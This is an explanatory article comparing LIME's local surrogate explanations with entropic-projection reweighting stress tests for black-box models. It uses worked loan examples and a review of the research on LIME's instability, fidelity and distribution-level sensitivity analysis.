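# Explaining a model with perturbed inputs (LIME) or with reweighted data (distribution-level stress tests)

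## Two ways to question a model from the outside

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples to turn a list of input values into an output, such as a probability or a yes or no. Lenders, insurers, employers and hospitals use these models to help make decisions about people, and many of the models are too complicated to read. A random forest can combine a thousand decision trees, and a neural network can hold millions of fitted numbers. Anyone who wants to know how such a model responds to a person's age or income often has to work from the outside, by comparing inputs with outputs. A black-box model is a trained model that one can query for outputs but whose workings one does not inspect. The term describes access rather than complexity, so even a one-line formula is a black box to an auditor who sees only its outputs.

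LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) starts from one input, generates artificial variants of it and fits a simple model to the black-box model's outputs on those variants. A distribution-level stress test leaves a set of real records unchanged but gives some more weight than others, for example to raise the average age. The analyst then measures how the model's average output and error rate change. Either method can lead an analyst to conclude that "age has little influence on this model". On the same model and data, the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions even when both calculations are correct.

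### A loan model and five applicants

Suppose a trained model f predicts whether a lender will refuse a loan application. X_i denotes the values on applicant i's form, and Y_i denotes the lender's actual decision (1 for refusal, 0 for approval). The output f(X_i) is a probability of refusal, and an output of 0.5 or more counts as a predicted refusal. A test set is a collection of such records that were not used in training. Statisticians call Y_i the true label, meaning only that it records what the lender did, even if a refusal was unjust.

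The five applicants below are fictional, and a real test set would run to thousands of records.

| Applicant | Age | Years in current job | Debt-to-income ratio | Lender's decision (Y) | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 2 | 45% | refused (1) | 0.80 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 40% | refused (1) | 0.60 |
| C | 40 | 8 | 30% | approved (0) | 0.30 |
| D | 50 | 20 | 25% | refused (1) | 0.20 |
| E | 55 | 30 | 20% | approved (0) | 0.10 |

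The model gets four of the five applicants right. Its one error is D, whose output of 0.20 counts as a predicted approval although the lender refused. Suppose also that f depends only on the debt-to-income ratio and ignores age and years in the job, which are also on the form. An outsider could not know this, and wants to find out which variables matter, in which direction and how strongly, and perhaps for which applicants the predictions are wrong.

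Some basic statistics will help. A probability distribution lists the values that can occur and how probable each one is. A data set defines one in the plainest way, by giving every record the same probability, here 1/5. The mean of a variable is its average under that distribution, so the mean age in the table is 40 and the mean output of f is 0.40. If the records have unequal weights w_1, ..., w_5 that add up to 1, the mean age becomes

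w_1 × 25 + w_2 × 30 + w_3 × 40 + w_4 × 50 + w_5 × 55.

The mean can therefore move while every record stays exactly as it was.

Correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no such relation) to 1 (they rise together). Older applicants in the table have less debt, and the correlation between age and debt ratio is about −0.99, much tighter than one would expect in real data. Linear regression goes a step further and fits the straight-line formula itself, with the coefficients that make the sum of squared gaps between formula and data as small as possible. Fitting the outputs of f to age gives roughly

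output ≈ 0.40 − 0.022 × (age − 40),

so each extra year goes with a predicted probability about two percentage points lower. The line fits well, and yet f contains no age term at all. It describes these five people. It does not describe what f would return for one of them at a different age with the same debts.

### One applicant with other values, or a group with another average

Applicant A might ask whether being 55 would change the output if the rest of the form stayed the same. An analyst who can query f enters the new age and still gets 0.80. Lowering the debt ratio from 45% to 30% reduces the output to 0.30, so the output for A depends on debt rather than age. Each altered form is a perturbed input, an artificial input made by changing some features of a real one or by drawing new feature values. LIME uses many perturbed inputs and summarises the outputs with a weighted linear regression.

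The lender's risk officer instead wants to know how the model would behave if the applicants' mean age were 45 rather than 40. The analyst can't answer that from a single form, but can give older applicants more weight. With weights of 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.33 for A to E, the mean age is about 45, and the weighted mean of the outputs falls from 0.40 to 0.29. Many other sets of weights would also give a mean of 45, but entropic projection gives this one because it is, in a precise sense, the closest to equal weights. The error rate rises from 20% to 27%, because D, the only applicant the model gets wrong, now has a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.20. Neither calculation needs a new query to f.

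An older pool of applicants therefore gets fewer predicted refusals, even though the model does not use age. Both results are correct. Giving older applicants more weight also gives more weight to their low debts, which affect the output of f, while changing the age on A's form leaves A's debts unchanged. Someone checking whether the model penalises the young needs the result for A, and someone forecasting next year's refusals needs the result for the group.

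*Explaining machine learning models using entropic variable projection* (Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) applies the group calculation to Adult Income, a public data set of about 32,000 people in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Giving people weights that increase with age raises the average age from about 38.6 to 45. The share of predicted high earners also rises, and the team concludes that age has a positive impact on having a higher income. The word "impact" needs care because, as the loan table shows, a rise of this kind can come from age or from anything that tends to accompany age. To tell these cases apart, Bachoc and colleagues propose an additional stress that forces the correlation between two inputs to zero. Their slides for a later talk, *Global explanation of machine learning with sensitivity analysis* (Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues,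 2020), present the same data as a bank-loan problem, though the label is still income.

### Scope and source of the inputs

LIME and reweighting differ in two easily confused respects, the first of which is scope. LIME explains the model's result for a single case (a local explanation), while a stress test describes the model's behavior over a whole data set (a global explanation). Bachoc and colleagues regard the two as complementary. A person who receives a refusal letter wants to know the reason for that refusal and has little interest in how the model treats everyone else. Someone who has to understand the model as a whole cannot do so by reading a separate explanation for every person in a large database.

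The two methods also differ in where their inputs come from. LIME needs outputs for inputs that nobody submitted, so the analyst must be able to run f. Reweighting needs only a table of existing records and their predictions. In its 2020 slides, the Bachoc team calls this ideal for auditing, and it helps when a company will share its predictions but not its model. However, the table has no outputs for applicants who are not in it.

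A weakness of generated inputs is that they can be unlike the training data. Applicant E is 55 and has spent 30 years in the same job. Changing only the age to 25 would describe someone who started the job five years before being born, but the model would still return a number. Each value is plausible by itself, since other applicants are 25 and E really has 30 years of service, but the training data don't contain the combination. An input can also be unlike the training data because a single value is outside the range of the examples. The model's output for such an input may be a poor guide to how it treats real people, because no training example constrained the output there. This does no harm for the f in the loan table, because age is not in the formula, but an outsider can't know that in advance.

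In *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, an earlier version of their paper, Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) argue, as a main objection to raising one variable step by step, that the procedure ignores correlations between variables and may produce outliers. How often this happens, and how much it distorts an explanation, has to be measured. Unfamiliar inputs can also be worth testing. A lender that opens branches in a new region will receive forms unlike any it has on file, and it has good reason to check beforehand how the model handles them.

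A method can use generated or observed inputs whether its scope is local or global. For example, *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) studies whole populations by moving the records to new values.

### Where the methods come from

LIME was developed to help users decide whether to trust a model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Its opening example is a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare that list with what they know about flu.

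Developers already checked their models by measuring accuracy on records held back from training. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this insufficient, partly because real-world data often differ from the data at hand, and partly because some faults don't prevent a model from scoring very well. They cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the held-back records. A model could use the ID number and score well on both, but an explanation that lists "patient ID" among the reasons would expose the problem. They also wanted a method that would work for any classifier, including kinds not yet invented, so LIME treats the model as a black box, which is what "model-agnostic" in its name means.

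Reweighting has an older history in engineering, in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a computer simulation's output depends on its uncertain inputs. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012; published in a journal in 2015) studies the probability of rare failures. In one case, a dyke protects an industrial site from a river, and four inputs are uncertain: the flow rate, the friction of the river bed, and the level of the bed upstream and downstream. Failure, meaning that water overtopped the dyke, occurred in about 86 of 100,000 simulated draws.

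The engineer then asks how that probability would change if the mean flow rate were higher than assumed. Running the simulation again would answer this, but for many industrial codes each run takes a lot of computing time. Lemaître and colleagues instead kept the existing runs and reweighted them to shift the mean of each input by up to one standard deviation (a measure of the input's spread) in either direction. A higher mean flow rate made failure much more likely, a higher friction coefficient made it much less likely, and the two bed levels hardly mattered. Simulations had been reused this way before, and they cite a 1987 article by Beckman and McKay on estimating results under different distributions from the same simulation.

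In the river study, Lemaître and colleagues assume that all the inputs are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Raising the mean flow rate therefore does not change the distribution of the bed levels, and the whole change in failure probability is due to the flow rate. This assumption does not carry over to loans, because a lender cannot choose how its applicants' characteristics are related, as an engineer can when specifying input distributions. In the loan table, a higher mean age came with lower debt.

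Bank stress tests use a similar idea. *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests* (Summer and Breuer, 2019) describes a bank stress test as a search for plausible scenarios that would cause losses large enough to seriously damage the bank's business. *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) points out that scenarios chosen by hand may leave out dangerous ones or include ones too far-fetched to take seriously. It treats a scenario as a whole probability distribution over the risk factors, where earlier practice used one set of values, and searches systematically for the worst. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) gives the general form of the problem, which is to find the largest expected loss among all distributions P whose divergence from the best estimate, P_0, is at most k. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler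 (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another. The analyst chooses k by hand, with a larger k for greater uncertainty about P_0.

The bankers' problem is the reverse of the engineers' problem. Lemaître and colleagues fix the change they want to study, such as a new mean, and look for the distribution that achieves it with the least divergence, whereas Breuer and Csiszár fix the permitted divergence and look for the distribution that does the most damage. The risk officer's question about an average age of 45 is like the engineers' problem. The mathematics of the two problems is still close. The river study rests on a 1975 result by Imre Csiszár, who co-wrote the banking papers, and Fabrice Gamboa co-wrote both the river study and the work on Adult Income.

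Bachoc and colleagues adapted the engineers' version to machine learning, but they argue that a trained model's inputs must follow the distribution it learned from. Engineers may run a simulation at any input because, for example, the equations of river flow hold even for a flood that has never happened. A trained model is based on examples instead of such equations, and they write that evaluating it at every possible point "does not make any sense".

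## How LIME explains one prediction

After LIME gets f's outputs for variants of a case, it weights each variant by its closeness to the case. It then fits a simple formula to the outputs using these weights and reports the formula's coefficients as the explanation. This formula is a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the black-box model near one input.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues separate the inputs that f uses from the features that appear in the explanation. A text classifier may run on long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while the explanation has to be about words. Each case x therefore gets a second description x′ made of zeros and ones, in which a 1 means that some component, such as a word, is present. Every variant has both descriptions too: z goes into f, and z′ goes into the surrogate g. LIME looks for the g that minimises

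L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))².

The squared term is the gap between the surrogate and the black-box model on one variant, and the sum runs over all the variants. The factor π_x(z) is the proximity kernel, which sets how much each variant counts:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A variant identical to x has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02.

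Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, since a formula with hundreds of terms explains little. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear formulas with at most K non-zero coefficients. Trying every set of K features would take too long, so they first run a lasso, a regression whose penalty forces many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the remaining K features by least squares. According to its documentation, *lime package*, the software instead defaults to selecting up to ten features for a table and fitting them by ridge regression, whose penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients pulls all of them towards zero.

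Querying f takes most of the computing time. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

### Variants of a text, an image and a table row

LIME perturbs a text by deleting words. The original version randomly picks how many words to keep, then which ones. A word gets a large coefficient if the output of f tends to change when that word is missing. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism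 class.

For an image, the software divides the picture into patches of similar neighboring pixels, called superpixels, then covers a random selection of them with grey or another reference color. The patches limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". No list of patches can explain that label, because the tone is everywhere in the picture.

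For tables, LIME draws new values, since there is no obvious equivalent of deleting a word. An application form without an age, for example, is not a valid input. LIME draws each column separately, so it can produce combinations that no real applicant has. For a category, such as type of employment, it draws each value in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data. For a number, it draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the standard deviation of that column in the training data.

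According to *lime package*, that bell curve is centered on the training mean by default, even though LIME is supposed to explain the model near the case. The option sample_around_instance centers it on the case instead. If the five applicants in the loan table were the training data, LIME would draw ages for Applicant A, who is 25, from a bell curve around 40 with a standard deviation of about 11. Only about 15% of the draws would fall within five years of A's age, and about 2.5%, or 125 out of 5,000, would also have a debt ratio within five points of A's.

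By default the software also discretises numeric columns by cutting each one into quartiles, four bands with equal numbers of training records. To create a variant, it draws a band for each column and then a value inside that band. For each column, the surrogate receives only a 1 if the variant landed in the same band as the case and a 0 if it didn't, so the explanation consists of statements such as "debt ratio above 35%: +0.56". The sample_around_instance option has no effect in this mode, and about three quarters of the draws in each column fall outside the case's band.

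The proximity kernel does little to correct for this. The default width σ for a table of d columns is 0.75√d, and the software uses the square root of the kernel given above, which is exp(−D²/2σ²). After discretisation, D² is the number of columns in which the variant falls outside the case's band. A variant that differs in every column therefore has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, whatever the number of columns, compared with 1 for the case itself. With default settings, the neighborhood is thus only loosely local.

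Bachoc and colleagues instead write that LIME creates its data by "changing randomly the labels or by bootstrapping the observations". The standard table sampler does neither. Bootstrapping means drawing whole observed records at random with replacement. Drawing a category at its training frequency is like bootstrapping a single column, but LIME draws each column separately and generates new numerical values. The label of each variant is whatever f returns for it, not a random change. The description fits some modifications of LIME better. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, mention one called DLIME, which uses clustering to select actual training records near the case, though by a fixed rule rather than at random.

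### Applicant A by hand

A calculation with two columns and three generated variants shows how the coefficients arise. Suppose applicant A, who is 25 with a debt ratio of 45%, falls in the age band "under 35" and the debt band "above 35%". As before, f depends only on debt and gives the outputs in the loan table.

| Variant | Age | Debt ratio | In A's age band | In A's debt band | Weight | Output of f |
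|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | 25 | 45% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| First | 30 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Second | 50 | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Third | 55 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The weights come from the default width for two columns. Weighted least squares, without the ridge penalty, gives

g = 0.06 + 0.16 × (in A's age band) + 0.56 × (in A's debt band).

For A this adds up to 0.78, close to the true output of 0.80. The age coefficient is a weighted average of two differences. Within A's debt band, the younger row's output is 0.20 higher than the older row's (0.80 against 0.60). Outside that band, it is 0.10 higher (0.20 against 0.10). The first difference gets 61% of the weight, so the coefficient is 0.16.

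In the explanation, being under 35 raises A's predicted probability of refusal by 16 percentage points, although f has no age term. The second variant happened to get a debt ratio of 40%, while A's is 45%. Both ratios are in the same band, so the regression cannot attribute the difference in output to debt and attributes it to age instead.

Suppose a second set of draws gives the three variants the same ages as before but debt ratios of 20%, 45% and 30%. The age coefficient is now −0.08 and the debt coefficient is 0.62. Debt has by far the larger coefficient both times, but the sign of the age coefficient depends on the draws. With thousands of draws, this random variation would average out and the age coefficient would settle near zero.

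### What the coefficients settle on

More samples bring the coefficients closer to a limit, which may not be what the analyst expects. The error from random sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of variants, so a run with 100 variants is about seven times as noisy as one with 5,000. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) calculated the limit for a linear f with discretised columns, dropping the penalty and measuring distance between the actual values instead of counting bands. They found that each coefficient is proportional to the slope of f in that variable, so a variable that f ignores gets a coefficient of zero.

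The factor of proportionality depends on the kernel width and on where the case sits in its band, and it can be zero or negative. Suppose that f rises steadily with age, and that the applicant is half a standard deviation older than average. The band then runs from the mean to 0.67 standard deviations above it. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, the coefficient for age is positive if the kernel is wider than about 0.7 standard deviations, negative if it is narrower, and zero at the crossover, where age disappears from the explanation. The sign changes even though the slope of f stays the same, because the coefficient compares applicants inside the band with those outside it. With a narrow kernel, most of the weight outside the band falls on slightly older applicants just above its upper edge, whose outputs are higher.

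Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default implementation and no longer requires f to be linear. Without a penalty, the limiting coefficient of column j reduces to

β_j = (weighted mean output of variants in the case's band for j) − (weighted mean output of all other variants).

Because neither the draws nor the weights depend on where in a band a value lies, two applicants who fall into the same band in every column get the same explanation in the limit, even if f gives them very different outputs. The number of bands also affects the explanation. Suppose a column has a bell-shaped distribution, the model's output rises steadily along it, and the case is near the average. With five bands, the middle one straddles the mean, so the mean output is the same inside and outside it, and the coefficient is zero although the column matters a great deal. With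 four bands there is no middle band, so this particular cancellation can't occur.

Kernel width can also change the sign of a default coefficient if the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose being in A's age band adds 0.20 to the output for people in A's debt band and subtracts 0.10 for everyone else. A very narrow kernel keeps mainly variants in A's debt band, so the age coefficient is close to +0.20. A very wide kernel counts all variants equally. A quarter of them are in that debt band, so the coefficient is 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.75 × 0.10 = −0.025. The default width for two columns gives 0.003. Each value is a correct average over its own neighborhood. But someone who sees only the 0.003 will conclude that age is irrelevant, even though being in A's age band adds 20 percentage points for people in A's debt band.

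No one has found a general rule for choosing the width. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe the usual practice as trying several settings and seeing whether the explanations make sense, which they note invites error and bias. An analyst who keeps the explanation that looks sensible is also less likely to discover problems with the model, which is part of the reason for using LIME.

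### Seeds, small weights and two repairs

The random seed is the number from which the software starts its random draws. Fixing it makes a run repeatable, but the explanation still depends on which seed the analyst chose. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) shows this on a credit-risk model by running LIME ten times for the same person. With well-chosen settings, the explanations depended mainly on the credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments in the past year, which makes financial sense, but with poorly chosen settings, each run produced a different regression line. A lender relying on one such run would be giving a rejected applicant reasons that the next run might not reproduce.

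Drawing more variants helps, but Zhao and colleagues found that computing time grows in proportion to the number of variants. For their image network, a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 variants, and three LIME runs under that limit on the same photograph of a Bernese mountain dog highlighted noticeably different patches.

Their repair, BayLIME, combines the fitted coefficients with a prior estimate, which can come from explanations of similar cases or from a different explanation method. For a single numerical feature, and with every variant given the same weight w, the result is

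coefficient = [λ / (λ + αwn)] × prior + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] × fitted value.

Here n is the number of variants, α is the precision of the new data (higher if the outputs lie closer to a straight line), and λ is the weight of the prior, measured in data points. Suppose that two runs give fitted values of 0.2 and 0.4 and the prior is 0.3. If λ equals αwn, BayLIME reports 0.25 and 0.35, which halves the disagreement between the runs. An incorrect prior of 0.9 would also have halved it. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence for a BayLIME explanation unless there is a separate reason to believe the prior. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists bias from incorrect priors as BayLIME's main limitation in its review of LIME variants.

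The same formula helps explain why ordinary LIME can be unstable. A ridge penalty acts like a prior of zero, so if the weights w are tiny, the penalty dominates and every coefficient shrinks towards zero. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, identify this shrinkage as the main cause of LIME's instability on images. When they ran LIME twice on one image, with 16,384 variants and a different seed each time, the overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise.

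Their argument is easiest to follow for an image with 20 patches. LIME hides each patch with probability one half, so a typical variant has ten hidden patches. With a kernel width of 0.25, the software's default for images, such a variant has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a variant with one hidden patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. Variants with at most one hidden patch make up about 2 in 100,000 draws, so a run of 16,384 draws would contain about 0.33 of them on average.

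These weights apply when distance is the number of hidden patches. The documentation's default for images is cosine distance, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. An image with half its patches hidden is only 0.29 away from the original on that measure, and the kernel formula in the original paper gives it a weight of about 0.25. The weights therefore fall close to zero only for some combinations of distance and width, and an analyst should check both before attributing a problem to the number of samples.

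GLIME builds LIME's weights into the sampling. It draws nearby variants more often and counts all variants equally, whereas LIME draws mostly distant variants and then gives them little weight. For images, GLIME keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is 0.73 when σ = 1. A typical variant of a 20-patch image therefore keeps about 15 patches, while a typical LIME variant keeps ten and gets a weight of 0.00005. Both methods converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows, and Tan and colleagues prove that GLIME converges exponentially faster when the regression has a penalty.

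Some widths remain unusable even with the repair. At σ = 0.25, the same formula keeps each patch with probability 0.9999999, so all 16,384 variants in a run would most likely be copies of the original image. Two runs with different seeds would then agree perfectly but provide no information about the individual patches.

Tan and colleagues also propose versions of GLIME that change the neighborhood, for example by adding small random changes to the image instead of hiding patches. This removes the dependence on the reference color, and they report a closer match to f near the image. Such a version no longer converges to the same explanation as LIME, because it measures the effect of changing pixels slightly rather than removing whole patches. A user may reasonably want either measurement.

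### Fidelity close to the case

A stable explanation can still describe the black-box model f poorly. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match f's on a stated set of inputs. With each explanation, the software returns a fidelity score, R², which is the share of the variation in f's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. An R² of 1 is a perfect match. The score is an average over the variants, and most variants are not close to the case.

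*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured how much such an average can hide. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of two-dimensional points, and chose 50 locations where the network's probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each location, he drew 3,000 random points from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula whose output is always a probability. He then measured the squared difference between the formula's probability and the network's on 4,500 new points from the same distribution.

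| Distance from the target | Share of test points | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All points | 100% | 0.0536 |

Close to the target, the squared disagreement was 0.1094, about twice the overall figure. This corresponds to a typical gap of 33 percentage points in probability, compared with 23 points for the whole neighborhood. Because the overall figure is the average of the three regions weighted by their shares, the innermost region contributes less than a tenth of it, even though that is the region an explanation of this one case is supposed to describe.

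Burger also compared the surrogates with a rule that returns the same average probability everywhere. The surrogates' squared disagreement was 74% lower than that rule's over the whole neighborhood, but only 26% lower within 0.3 of the target. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions gave almost the same disagreement near the target, 0.1093, so the pattern does not come from the way he trained them.

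Much of the effect's size comes from the experiment's design. All 50 targets lie on the decision boundary, where the network's output changes quickly and a simple formula approximates it least well. The half-moons have a radius of about 1, so random points with a standard deviation of 1 cover much of the data set. Burger also fitted the surrogates without LIME's software or its proximity weights, which favor nearby points and would probably have reduced the error near each target. The experiment therefore does not estimate LIME's usual error, but it does give a reason to report a fidelity score close to the case as well as an overall one, as Burger recommends.

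Khadka and colleagues point out a different problem with cases far from the boundary. Nearly all the nearby variants may get the same decision from f, and a surrogate can then match every one of them without containing any information about what would change the decision. Their method, ABLE, starts from points near the case, searches for pairs of inputs that lie just on either side of the nearest stretch of boundary, and fits the surrogate to those pairs. It had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 combinations of data set and neural network, ahead of both LIME and GLIME. For a rejected applicant with a predicted refusal probability of 0.99, ABLE's explanation describes the model around the nearest approval, which may be far from the applicant's form.

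## How reweighting stresses a data set

The weights that raised the mean age in the loan table to 45 came from a method called entropic projection. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues first described it in *Entropic Variable Boosting for Explainability & Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018). Max Halford joined the team for later versions of the paper, and a journal published it in 2023.

### The closest data set with a new mean

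Suppose three applicants have 0, 1 and 2 late payments, and f predicts a refusal only for the one with 2. With equal weights, the mean number of late payments is 1 and the predicted refusal rate is 0.333. An analyst wants to know what the predicted refusal rate would be if the mean were 1.5.

The new mean does not settle the answer by itself. Weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 1.5 and give a refusal rate of 0.50, while weights of 0.25, 0 and 0.75 have the same mean and give 0.75. Every rate in between is also possible. Bachoc and colleagues choose the weights with the smallest KL divergence from the original equal weights. For n records with weights w_1, ..., w_n that add up to 1, this divergence is

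KL = Σ w_i × log(n × w_i),

where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero for equal weights and grows as the weights become more uneven. It is infinite for any distribution that gives probability to an input outside the data set, which is why the closest distribution always reuses the existing records. Ethik AI's *How It Works*, a guide to the team's Python package ethik, compares this to loading a die. To raise the average roll, one makes the 6 more likely instead of replacing it with a 7.

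| Weights for 0, 1 and 2 late payments | Mean | KL divergence | Predicted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0, 0.500, 0.500 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.500 |
| 0.083, 0.333, 0.583 | 1.5 | 0.211 | 0.583 |
| 0.116, 0.268, 0.616 | 1.5 | 0.197 | 0.616 |
| 0.250, 0, 0.750 | 1.5 | 0.536 | 0.750 |

The smallest KL divergence at a mean of 1.5 is 0.197, so entropic projection gives a refusal rate of 0.616. Minimising the sum of squared differences from equal weights would instead select the row with a refusal rate of 0.583.

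Minimising the divergence makes statistical sense because it gives the most even weights that produce the required mean, so the result depends as little as possible on a handful of records. This is because the divergence equals log n minus the entropy of the weights, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread, as Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropic Projection Alignment*. But a real population may not change in the most even way. If next year's applicants average 1.5 late payments, and nobody has more than 2, their predicted refusal rate could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. The 0.616 is the predicted rate under the most even reweighting, so it is a forecast only if the real change resembles that one.

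### Why the weights are exponential

At the minimum, no small change that respects the constraints can reduce the divergence. With three applicants, only one kind of change keeps both the total weight and the mean fixed: taking 2δ from the applicant with one late payment and giving δ to each of the others, or the reverse. The derivative of w × log(3w) is log(3w) + 1, so for a small δ the divergence changes by

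δ × [log(3w_0) + log(3w_2) − 2 log(3w_1)],

where the subscripts are the numbers of late payments. Setting the bracket to zero gives w_1² = w_0 × w_2. Each additional late payment must therefore multiply the weight by the same factor r, and the weights are in the proportions 1, r and r². A mean of 1.5 then requires r² − r − 3 = 0, so r is 2.303. Dividing 1, 2.303 and 5.303 by their sum of 8.606 gives 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616.

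The same argument works for any number of records. If x_i is record i's value of the stressed feature, the derivative log(n × w_i) + 1 has to equal a constant plus ξ × x_i, where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the multiplier for the constraint on the mean. Solving for the weights gives

w_i = exp(ξ × x_i) / Σ exp(ξ × x_j).

In the example, ξ is log 2.303, or 0.834. A positive ξ gives more weight to records with high values, and a negative ξ gives more weight to records with low values. The weights are equal when ξ = 0, and no record's weight reaches zero at any ξ.

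There is usually no formula for ξ, but a computer can find it by minimising

H(ξ) = log[(1/n) × Σ exp(ξ × x_i)] − ξ × t,

where t is the target mean. The slope of H at any ξ is the weighted mean minus t, so the slope is zero exactly where the weighted mean equals the target. The second derivative is the weighted variance of the feature, which is positive unless all records have the same value. H is therefore convex: it has the shape of a bowl, with a single lowest point and no false minimum for the search to get stuck in. For the three applicants, the slope is −0.5 at ξ = 0 and about +0.08 at ξ = 1, so the lowest point lies between them. It exists whenever t is strictly between the smallest and largest observed values.

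The source code in Ethik AI's *Module ethik.base_explainer* first rescales each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a single feature, the search for ξ starts at 0 and stops once the weighted mean is within a hundredth of a standard deviation of the target. If the search never gets that close, the code returns ξ = 0 and marks the row as not converged. It then reports the unstressed average, and a user who overlooks the marker could conclude that the feature has no influence.

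### What reweighting preserves

The weight of a record depends only on its value of the stressed feature. Among records with the same value, reweighting therefore leaves the distribution of all other columns unchanged, including the model's predictions and the true labels. For example, if 60% of applicants with two late payments rent their homes, raising the mean number of late payments gives this group more weight, but it multiplies the weights of renters and owners in the group by the same factor, so the renters' share of the group is still 60%.

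This follows because the total KL divergence is the divergence of the stressed feature's own distribution plus the average divergence of everything else given that feature. Making the second term positive would increase the total without bringing the mean any closer to its target, so the term is zero for the closest distribution.

The stressed average of the model's output is therefore

Σ p(v) × m(v),

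where p(v) is the new share of records with value v, and m(v) is the average output among those records. The stress changes p(v) and leaves m(v) alone. In the loan table, m(v) falls with age even though f ignores age, which is why the older pool got fewer predicted refusals.

The Ethik AI guide explains slightly differently why the reweighted data are realistic. It begins with a crude stress on Adult Income, doubling the weight of everyone aged 30 or under and halving everyone else's. It then warns that changing the distribution of age alone may create unrealistic individuals, such as an 18-year-old with a PhD, and proposes minimizing the KL divergence to prevent this. However, if the crude weights apply to whole records, they could not create such a person either, because keeping the records whole rules out impossible combinations. The KL criterion instead selects one set of weights from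 the many that reach the target.

Reweighting can change the correlations between input variables, although Bachoc and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the method preserves them. Suppose that, of the three applicants, the ones with 0 and 2 late payments have a mortgage and the one with 1 does not. With equal weights, the correlation between late payments and having a mortgage is zero. With weights of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, it is 0.44. No applicant has changed, but the one with two late payments and a mortgage now has most of the weight.

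The claim holds exactly when all the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, because exponential weights then move the center of the distribution without changing its width or correlations. In other data, correlations stay roughly the same if the relations between variables are close to linear and the stress hardly changes the spread of the stressed feature. An analyst can't assume these conditions hold for many real features, such as income or number of late payments, because their distributions are too skewed.

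### Several constraints at once

An analyst can stress anything that is an average of some function of the records, including several such averages together. The weights become

w_i ∝ exp(ξ_1 × Φ_1(i) + ... + ξ_k × Φ_k(i)),

where ∝ means "proportional to", Φ_1 to Φ_k are the functions whose averages the analyst fixes, and each has its own multiplier. H is still convex, provided that none of the functions is redundant, and the computer now searches over k numbers instead of one.

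A stress on two means uses the two features as Φ. A stress that changes a variance but keeps the mean at m uses x and x² as Φ, with targets m and m² + v, where v is the new variance. Raising the variance of the three applicants' late payments from 0.667 to 0.8 while keeping their mean at 1 gives weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the refusal rate rises from 0.333 to 0.40. Ethik AI's guide describes a shortcut that fixes only the average of (x − m)². On lopsided data the mean can then move away from m, in which case the variance of the reweighted data no longer equals the target. Bachoc and colleagues avoid this by including x itself in Φ.

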